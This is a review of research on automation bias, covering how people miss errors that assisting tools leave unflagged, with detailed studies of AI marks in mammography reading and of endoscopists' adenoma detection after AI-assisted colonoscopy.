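The aid also gave some wrong recommendations, which the instruments contradicted. Students followed about two-thirds of these, although they had learned that the instruments were always right. Following an aid's wrong advice is called an error of commission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports both kinds of error in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals.

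People caught 95% of the tool's misses with Dixon's miss-prone aid, 59% in Skitka's flight task and about a third with Parasuraman's constant computer. Differences in the aids' recall don't explain the whole range. One version of the constant computer missed seven of 16 faults, and people still overlooked most of those seven. Dixon's students were told to expect misses and to give both tasks equal priority, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right. Parasuraman's participants knew that the computer could fail but were told to concentrate on something else.

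### When reporting an error takes extra work

A person who notices a tool's error may still leave it if correcting it is a nuisance. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 crowdworkers, who each checked ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, that the participant believed an AI had extracted. The researchers had actually prepared the figures and put errors in some of them. All participants could mark a figure as wrong, but half had to enter the correct figure when they did.

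Participants who had to enter the right figure reported fewer errors. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and an analysis that adjusted for participants' backgrounds found no difference. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the AI was wrong. Counting corrections would therefore be a poor way to compare how carefully the two groups checked.

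Checking time would not have identified the careless checkers either, because participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. The kind of error mattered more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a slip such as two confused digits, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, and 31% of those where spotting the error required applying the definitions in the instructions.

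About 1,230 participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favorably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making people more skeptical would make them better checkers. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, and the AI offered a figure for every table, so the experiment is better evidence about errors of commission than about unflagged items.

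### Remedies

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Researchers have had more success when they let people experience the tool's failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. In the test after training, those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice, but this did not reliably stop them from following wrong advice. The experiment did not test whether the extra checking would last through months of correct diagnoses.

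Early failures had no such effect in *Bias in the Loop*. The first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all correct for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. One possible reason is that participants who overlooked the early errors could not learn from them, whereas a trainer can point out a failure.

Another remedy is to give the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used the same kind of flight simulation over three half-hour sessions. For 40 minutes, all groups caught few of the computer's misses. Some participants then monitored the instruments themselves for ten minutes. When the computer took over again, they caught more of its misses than people who had used it throughout. The benefit continued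 in the blocks that followed, although the whole experiment lasted only 90 minutes.

Switching back and forth might also make people worse at a task after the computer has done it for them. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in 24 young adults who alternated between manual and automatic control in ten-minute blocks. They found no lasting drop in manual performance, but the blocks were too short to show any loss of skill that develops over months of automation.

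Graded alarms address the cry-wolf effect by showing the user how likely a problem is, for example with separate signals for "possible" and "probable". *Supporting attention allocation in multitask environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared graded alarms with yes-or-no alarms while people also did a second task. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, complied more with its alarms and did better on both tasks. The study did not follow people after the experiment. Grading changes the information in alarms more than in silence. A user still has to decide what to do with items that get no alarm, unless the system shows how close they came to getting one.

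In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of omission and commission than others. Holding people accountable for other parts of the job did not have this effect, so an employer who checks only how quickly reviewers finish should not expect them to catch more of what the tool misses. The benefit lasted for the experimental task, but longer-term effects remain untested. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a small bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but this did not reduce errors. They suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best.

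Breaks are an old remedy for plain fatigue, and they work quickly but need repeating. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Jenkins (1958) in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. A break can restore a person's attention to the display, but she learns nothing new from it about how often her tool misses something.

### Failures every few minutes

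Most of these experiments used students or other volunteers, for whom missing a fault had no serious consequences. The sessions were also short. Even the participants in Parasuraman's experiment whose computer had constant reliability used it for only two hours over four sessions, whereas a radiologist or programmer may use the same tool for years.

The tools also failed far more often than most tools in use. Parasuraman's computer missed a fault every five minutes at its better setting, and Dixon's miss-prone aid missed one every 75 seconds on average. With tool A from the previous section, someone who spent a minute on each unflagged item would encounter a miss about once in 30 hours of reading, and might not recognize it. Frequent failures remind people to keep checking, so people at work may check less than these volunteers did. But they may also have more reason to check, because they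 know the consequences of missing a tumour or a bomb. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to limit performance after a total failure even if the automation had been at least 99% reliable, but the most reliable version they tested caught 87.5% of faults.

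## Radiologists reading X-rays with AI marks

Radiologists check screening mammograms, the breast X-rays offered to women without symptoms, for cancer. Fewer than one in a hundred of these women has it, and a reader in the British programme looks at more than 5,000 women's images a year. In the mid-1980s, programmers began writing software to help find these cancers. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging*, the FDA approved the first commercial system in 1998. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, agreed to pay for it, and by 2010 American radiologists used such software on about 74% of mammograms.

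### The older software and its second look

Radiologists call this older software computer-aided detection, or CAD. Its makers intended it for second reading. A radiologist could add a finding after seeing the marks, but was not supposed to drop a finding because the software hadn't marked it.

In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight readers at two British centres followed this procedure on mammograms from about 10,000 women. The software marked the right place in 80 of the 85 cancers that the original readers had found. It also put at least one mark on 64% of a sample of mammograms from women without cancer. At that rate, about 6,300 of the healthy women in the study would have had false alarms. The software marked 119 cancers in the right place, including 39 that doctors diagnosed only later,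 so about 53 women had false alarms for every cancer correctly marked. The readers had trained for two months to dismiss false marks.

The readers called back 82% of the women whose cancer had a mark in the right place and 15% of those whose cancer did not. Software tends to mark the cancers that are easiest to see, so this gap doesn't show how much the marks influenced the readers. Many of the unmarked cancers were found only years later. Gilbert and colleagues concluded from the 15% that a missing mark had not misled the readers, but they had no unaided readings by the same people for comparison.

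In an Italian experiment, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*) asked 19 radiologists to read 120 mammograms unaided, then again one or two weeks later with printouts of marks made by computer-aided detection software. All 120 had originally passed as normal, but 31 of the women developed cancer within two years. The software left 16 of these cancers unmarked. The radiologists reported suspicion in 77 of the 304 unaided readings of those 16 cases, but in only 31 of the 304 readings with the software.

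The paper's main result leaves out this loss. Someone who uses the software as intended never withdraws a finding, so Ciatto and colleagues counted every cancer a radiologist found unaided as also found with the software. By that count, the software raised the share of cancers found from 32% to 42%. Using the radiologists' actual answers on the 16 unmarked cancers instead of the assumed ones lowers the share with the software to about 34%, which removes most of the benefit.

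These radiologists had little reason to trust the software's silence, since it marked fewer than half of the cancers in the set and put marks on 82% of the healthy women's mammograms. In Dixon and colleagues' laboratory experiment, frequent false alarms kept people checking a gauge. Here, radiologists dropped their suspicions about unmarked areas despite frequent false alarms, which suggests that marks can change how people judge the rest of an image even when the software misses many cancers. But the radiologists received no feedback during the experiment, and the same software had marked 94% of cancers in an earlier study, so they may have thought it missed few.

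In Ciatto's study, the radiologists always used the software second. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared separate groups. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms with the software's output available, and another 19 judged the same sets without it. Half of the sets showed cancer, and the researchers chose them so that the software failed to mark about half of the cancers correctly. The readers with the software found a smaller share of the cancers, and the difference was greatest for those the software had failed to mark correctly. Because the groups were separate, memory and practice can't explain the difference, but the groups may have differed in skill.

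Averages can hide such losses. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes British data in which a standard analysis found that the software had no net effect on detection, but a closer analysis found both gains and losses, depending on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) presents a regression method for separating the two effects and applies it to 50 readers who interpreted 180 mammograms with and without the software.

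Two large US studies of everyday practice found no evidence that the software made screening more accurate. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared screening centres that adopted it with others that didn't, and Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared mammograms read with and without it. In Lehman's study, radiologists who worked both ways found a smaller share of cancers when they used the software. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* attributes the disappointing results of such studies to false marks, which average one or two per case. Neglect of unmarked tissue may also have contributed, but records of diagnoses don't show where a radiologist looked.

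### What an eye tracker can show

For *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues placed an eye tracker in front of the screen to record where radiologists looked. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), the device shines two infrared lights at the eyes, a camera captures the reflections, and software uses them to calculate where on the screen the eyes are aimed.

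A fixation is a pause of the gaze on one spot. Dwell time is the total time the gaze stays within a region, such as a tumour. Coverage is the share of the image that the gaze passes close to, and researchers decide what counts as close. Gommers and colleagues drew a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle around each fixation. On a screen 60 cm away, that circle is about 5 cm across. Other researchers use smaller margins, so coverage figures from different studies are not comparable.

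Eye tracking helps distinguish three ways a radiologist can miss a cancer. In a search error, her eyes never land on it. In a recognition error, they rest on it too briefly for her to notice anything unusual. In a decision error, she looks at it for some time and dismisses it. Eye tracking can't show conclusively which error occurred, because people can look straight at something without noticing it and can notice things at the edge of their vision.

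If marks cause a radiologist to search less of the image, she should make more search errors on unmarked cancers. If she searches as before but takes the missing mark as evidence against her own suspicion, she should make more decision errors. In the formula for team recall, search errors lower v, the share of unflagged material she examines. Recognition and decision errors lower h, the share of problems she detects in what she examines.

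### Ten NHS readers and 14 missed cancers

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system made by Lunit. The system scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked any that scored 10 or more.

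The researchers chose a set of X-rays on which the AI made many errors. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on the X-rays of 14 of the 20 healthy women. On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

The same readers judged the same cases both times, so differences in skill or difficulty can't explain the drop. But everyone used the AI in the second round. Remembering the cases should have helped them, but they may have approached that round differently for reasons unrelated to the AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also quotes Taib describing the AI's misses as cases where it "failed to highlight the correct area", so some images may have had a mark in the wrong place, which could have distracted the reader from the cancer.

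For the 14 healthy women with false marks, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. The low scores on some marks may have reassured readers. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows a normal mammogram with three false marks that scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it as suspicious without AI, but only two did with AI.

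When readers used AI, they called back fewer women, both with and without cancer, which helped the healthy women and harmed those with cancer. The readers may have searched just as carefully but become more reluctant to call anyone back. Researchers faced the same ambiguity when volunteers reported fewer skips on Mackworth's clock, because the volunteers could have been noticing fewer skips or become more reluctant to report them.

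The gaze data suggest that readers searched somewhat less with AI. On the cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of about one fixation every 30 seconds. Taib and colleagues also report that correct marks did not change fixation behaviour, so readers do not seem to have simply rushed through the second round. The researchers conclude that the reduced search led readers to miss lesions. But a 6% drop in fixations is small compared with the fall in detection, and a rate for the whole case doesn't show whether a reader looked at the tumour. Some readers may have looked at it and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

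On cases with false alarms, fixations were slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds) than without it (0.56 seconds). AuntMinnie's article gives these figures for missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract gives them for false alarms. Readers also took longer on cases with more marks, with a median of 25 seconds for cases with none and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

The fall from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers that the AI misses, so its effect on screening depends on how many it misses. If an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers, readers who behaved as in this study would find about four of the other ten, compared with seven if they worked unaided. The AI would still increase the total found if its marks led readers to more than three cancers among the 90 that they would otherwise have missed.

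AuntMinnie quotes the researchers' advice that vendors should set thresholds to minimise misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms. The researchers add that this should not increase the number of marks. These aims conflict for a tool of fixed ability, because lowering the threshold adds marks. A better tool could achieve both, but the study doesn't show whether readers would then check unmarked tissue even less.

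The readers had limited experience with AI, and all used the same company's product. According to Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned in an editorial published with the study that radiologists long accustomed to a good AI could overlook a change in its performance after a software update, and she recommended that each institution test its AI regularly on images from its own population.

### Looking less can be efficient or neglectful

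In a study by Gommers and colleagues, twelve Dutch radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without an AI system called Transpara. Their accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. The radiologists found 87.2% of the cancers with AI and 81.7% without it. They correctly cleared 91.1% of the healthy women with AI and 89.0% without it, but either of these differences could be due to chance. Reading took about 30 seconds per examination with or without AI.

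With AI, the radiologists looked at 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1% without it, and spent longer looking at the cancers (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4). Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and it may well be. Most breast tissue is healthy, and if the AI marks nearly all cancers, a radiologist rarely gains anything by looking longer at unmarked tissue.

It would be neglect if that second would have revealed cancers the AI missed often enough to justify the time. Coverage falls whether or not it is neglect, and overall accuracy can improve even when it is, because gains on the many cancers the AI marks can outweigh losses on the few it misses. To tell the difference, researchers have to analyse the cancers the AI misses separately, checking whether radiologists look at them and whether they find fewer of them with AI than without it. They also have to weigh any loss against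 the time saved.

Gommers and colleagues compared search, recognition and decision errors among the cancers that radiologists missed. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, a summary of the study, reports no significant difference in these errors between reading with and without AI. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cancers that the AI left unmarked. The summary also reports that radiologists read faster when the AI rated an examination as low-risk. They could choose when to display the marks, and they tended to look over more of the breast before doing so and then concentrate on the marked regions. Looking widely first may have protected them from some of the loss that Taib and colleagues observed.

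*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a total can hide what readers neglect. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. Instead of using a real AI, the researchers prepared boxes that correctly marked 96 of the 120 lesions and appeared on 12 of the 60 normal images. The radiologists thought the boxes came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. They read all the images with the boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them.

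On the 96 correctly marked lesions, boxes made the radiologists look at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and take 4.9 seconds longer to read the image. They reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. Matsumoto and colleagues describe the pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly" and suggest that the effect of marks depends on the kind of image and task. The reading order may also have contributed to the difference in reading time, since all three radiologists read without boxes second and practice could have made them faster by then.

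The gaze analysis covers only correctly marked lesions, so it doesn't show how the radiologists searched when a lesion was unmarked. But we can use the published percentages to calculate how many unmarked lesions they found.

| Lesions found | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1: marked (of 96) | 67 | 80 |
| Radiologist 1: unmarked (of 24) | 14 | 17 |
| Radiologist 2: marked (of 96) | 79 | 95 |
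| Radiologist 2: unmarked (of 24) | 16 | 2 |
| Radiologist 3: marked (of 96) | 61 | 82 |
| Radiologist 3: unmarked (of 24) | 11 | 13 |

With boxes, Radiologist 2 found 16 more marked lesions but 14 fewer unmarked ones, so the total barely changed, from 95 to 97. Half of the 24 unmarked lesions were on images with a box in the wrong place, so distraction may explain some of the loss. The other two radiologists found slightly more unmarked lesions with boxes than without.

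Radiologist 2 was also the fastest, with a median of 5.2 seconds on marked lesions, while the others took more than 13. But they still looked at more of the lungs on those images when the boxes were shown than when they weren't. A thorough search of correctly marked images is therefore poor evidence of how someone handles an unmarked image. With only three readers, the study can't show how common Radiologist 2's behaviour is.

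Less specialised radiologists may get some of the benefit of AI. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study in which general radiologists with AI detected cancer at a similar rate to breast specialists. A hospital without a specialist might reasonably accept that its radiologists will check unmarked tissue somewhat less carefully in return for a gain of that size.

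### Marks from the start or after an unaided search

If showing AI marks from the start (concurrent reading) narrows a radiologist's search, hiding them until she has searched unaided should help. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites earlier work in which people relied too heavily on marks, especially when they saw them from the start rather than after making an initial decision.

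*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested when to show the marks, using experiments where most mammograms showed no cancer. People who searched first and then saw the marks missed fewer cancers than people who saw them immediately, and raised no more false alarms. In another experiment, people could request the marks but did so in only 34% of trials. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, although their false-alarm rate was 17% rather than 30%. Letting people choose when to get help therefore doesn't provide the same benefit as requiring them to search unaided first.

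Searching unaided before seeing the AI's advice does not by itself protect a radiologist's correct judgement. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong AI advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists who saw the advice first followed it in 65 of 180 cases, or 36%. When they made their own judgement first, they changed a correct judgement to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 cases, or 34%. The figures measure slightly different things, since some radiologists who saw the advice first would have made the same error without it.

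In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too*, Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. He also suggests they write a line whenever they disagree with the AI, so that after a year they have a record of where it fails in their department.

So second reading is a better remedy for search errors than for decision errors. To prevent decision errors, a clinic would also have to preserve the radiologist's unaided findings, for example by requiring her to record them before the marks appear and letting them stand unless a colleague reviews them. The makers of the older software asked radiologists not to drop unmarked findings, but Ciatto's results suggest that many would drop them if nobody kept a record. Second reading also takes longer, because the radiologist has to search the images fully and then go back over them.

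Radiologists' errors can also depend on how AI results are displayed and whether they are kept on record. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists judge 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with invented AI results. Twelve of these results were deliberately wrong, and they led the radiologists to make more errors than without AI. Radiologists missed fewer problems and raised fewer false alarms when a box outlined the suspicious region. They also raised fewer false alarms when they believed the AI's result would not stay in the patient's record. Only four of the wrong results were AI misses, so the study provides limited evidence about unmarked cancers.

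### When an AI score determines how many people look

A screening programme can use AI for more than marking images. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes programmes where AI replaces one of the two radiologists who normally read each examination, and others where it sorts examinations by risk. Sorting changes the share of cancers among the examinations a radiologist reads, which could affect how readily she calls women back.

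The Swedish MASAI trial tested using AI to sort screening examinations by risk. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read each examination with a low or moderate risk score, and two read each one with the highest score. These radiologists could also see the AI's marks. In the other group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

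The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. Some develop after a screening, but others were already visible and the readers missed them. If radiologists relied too much on the AI, this rate should rise. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase larger than the margin the researchers had set in advance. Screening with AI found about 81% of cancers, compared with 74% without it, and both correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. Radiologists in the AI group did about 44% fewer readings.

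MASAI is good evidence that a programme can rely on AI to decide which examinations don't need a second human reader. It doesn't show that people can safely skip what the AI leaves unmarked, because at least one radiologist still read every examination. It also doesn't show how thoroughly the radiologists searched. They may have neglected unmarked tissue somewhat, with the AI's help in finding other cancers more than making up for it.

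The trial's researchers also followed the women whom the readers had cleared, so they could find missed cancers without anyone rereading the images. Most users of flagging tools have no such way to detect misses.

Some researchers want to go further and remove low-risk examinations from radiologists' worklists. Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, discusses a study of whether AI could safely do this for nearly two thirds of mammograms. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial on the Gommers study in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe makes a similar case. He points out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists with AI. At one threshold, it would have flagged every cancer and cleared half of the healthy women. But the study included only 75 cancers, so even with none missed, the true miss rate could be as high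 as about 4%, with 95% confidence. The threshold was also chosen from the same data, so the AI may do worse elsewhere.

### How the public assigns blame

Patients may care how a doctor and an AI divided the work, even if the division doesn't make care less safe. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (*npj Digital Public Health*, 2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues found that people held hospitals more responsible for harm, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. Cambridge Judge Business School describes the results in *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*.

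A companion study varied the doctor's role. In the autonomous version, the AI did the main task and the doctor provided only limited oversight. In the sequential version, the AI produced a result that the doctor then reviewed or built on. In the interactive version, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's input. People assigned significantly less responsibility to the hospital in the interactive version and said they were less likely to file a complaint.

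A radiologist who examines only the areas an AI has marked does not make the independent assessment that softened people's reactions. The public might therefore blame her hospital more for a missed cancer than if she had searched the whole image, even if a full search would also have missed it. A hospital that adopted MASAI's procedure could face a similar problem. It might find more cancers than before but have more difficulty defending the ones it missed, because a lawyer could point out that the hospital had dropped the second reader based on the AI's score.

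## Colonoscopy with AI, and after it is switched off

A radiologist receives finished images, but an endoscopist, the doctor who does a colonoscopy, makes the images as she goes. She passes a flexible tube with a camera at its tip to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while she searches a screen for polyps. She mainly looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, so that she can remove them.

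AI software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. It can flag only what the camera shows, and folds in the bowel wall hide some polyps unless the doctor steers around them. The formula for team recall therefore needs another factor, e, the share of polyps that she brings into view:

team recall = e × [R·a + (1 − R)·v·h]

Suppose an AI helps a doctor find 88% of the polyps that come into view, up from 80%. If the doctor trusts the AI and hurries, so that 85% of polyps come into view instead of 95%, the share of all polyps found falls from 76% to just under 75%. The AI's recall, calculated from the video, would not fall.

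### Trials of AI detection

Researchers judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. *Computer-Aided Detection in Colonoscopy* (2026) counts more than 40 randomised trials in which AI increased polyp detection. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 trials, in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The gain was larger in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial of 795 patients in which endoscopists found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with AI and 46.6% without it.

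An examination counts towards the adenoma detection rate once the doctor finds one adenoma, even if she misses others. Back-to-back trials measure misses more directly. Doctors examine each patient twice in a row, and any adenoma found only the second time counts as missed in the first examination. *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* describes two such trials, CADeT-CS and one by Wallace and colleagues, in which AI significantly reduced the share of missed growths. These trials still can't count adenomas that stay out of view both times.

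Results outside these trials vary more. In *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, a randomised trial, experienced endoscopists had a detection rate of 43% without AI and 44% with it. In a much larger study, 42 randomly selected hospitals and clinics of the US Veterans Health Administration received AI devices and 97 served as controls. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies and found significantly higher detection with AI at every skill level. According to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, half of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey thought the AI raised too many false alarms, and a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

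### The Polish centres

Budzyń and colleagues studied what happens when endoscopists who are used to AI work without it. Four Polish centres installed AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 for a trial called ACCEPT. The equipment then switched the AI on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

The researchers looked back at diagnostic colonoscopies from September 2021 to March 2022. They compared examinations done without AI during the about three months before it was installed with those done without it during the about three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

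| | Examinations | With at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate in examinations without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patient's age and sex and the endoscopist, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Detection fell at all four centres and for most endoscopists, although many endoscopists had done too few examinations for their individual rates to be reliable.

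Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after. These adenomas are larger or look more dangerous under the microscope. The lack of a decline is only partly reassuring, because they were rare enough that chance could have hidden a loss of nearly half.

Even with AI on, detection was no higher than it had been before the centres installed it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could change how people read the randomised trials. If working with AI makes endoscopists worse when they work without it, a trial's control group performs below its normal level and the AI looks more useful than it is. This is less of a concern for the Veterans study, because its control endoscopists worked at other sites. In Poland, the gap between examinations with and without AI in the same months was small enough to be due to chance.

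### Why detection might have fallen

A comment that the journal published with the paper called the result "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). Deskilling suggests that endoscopists lost an ability, such as recognising a small, flat polyp when they see one. But they might have kept the ability and become less careful, drawing the camera back faster or checking fewer folds.

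Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They couldn't test this because they had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* cites an interview in which Romańczyk said the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without AI or did the examination differently.

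The short timescale also counts against lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time did not distort their comparison, because such experienced endoscopists are unlikely to change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes it less likely that AI eroded their skill. Whichever explanation is right, the doctors knew the AI was off during these examinations, so they were not relying on its silence. If AI caused the fall, they carried over a habit from when it was on.

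The patients also differed. Those examined without AI after the installation had a median age of 59, compared with 62 before, and adenomas are much less common in younger people. More of them were men, who have more adenomas. The researchers adjusted for both, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, so ages could still have differed within each group. They also didn't know why doctors had ordered the colonoscopy for 37% of patients.

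Workload is another possible cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived and suggests that busier doctors may have found less (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. Since these patients filled places that screening had left empty, the doctors' total workload may have grown less than these counts did. The suspension could also have changed which patients they saw.

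Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. At one, the rate dropped by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7%. Some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would explain why the highest rates fell most, but not why rates fell at all four centres.

Data from similar centres without AI would have helped to separate these explanations. If detection rates had also fallen there that winter, patients or workload would be the likelier cause. The 25.3% detection rate in examinations with AI on is consistent with both explanations. Doctors could have got worse and the AI made up part of the loss, or harder conditions could have lowered every result and the AI helped a little.

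### Objections and replies

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted that endoscopists had changed but disputed that the change was necessarily bad. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to the other parts. An endoscopist with AI might watch each frame less closely and spend more effort on bringing the whole bowel wall into view. In the formula, v and h would fall and e would rise.

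That could be a good exchange while the AI is on, but it leaves her worse off when the AI is switched off or fails to flag something. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore recommended that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. The Polish data can't show whether doctors made this exchange, because nobody measured how much of the bowel they brought into view.

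In the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov were concerned that Budzyń and colleagues had left sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also lead to cancer, out of their detection rate. These lesions look quite different from ordinary adenomas, and AI helps less with them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that the loss might be greater for serrated lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as a source of hypotheses and asked for properly controlled trials to test whether the effect is real.

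### Longer studies without a lasting loss

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and the same number without it, matched for patients' characteristics. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the centre introduced AI kept improving in the rooms without it, while those with lower rates showed no significant change.

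People can improve a good deal in three years for other reasons, so ordinary learning could have hidden a smaller harm from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, also notes that the team included developers of the AI. The editorial says the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but Budzyń and colleagues studied only experienced ones.

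A Norwegian trial is a closer test. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger, rather than at least one adenoma.

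| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced group while it was switched on. The group seems to have kept part of the gain afterwards, but that remaining gain disappears once the analysis accounts for who did the examinations. Three of the group's seven members, who had found fewer polyps than their colleagues from the start, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

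Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the AI was removed than before. The confidence interval runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 31% is unlikely in this group. But the Polish estimate is also uncertain, and its interval, from 11% to 47% lower, overlaps with this one.

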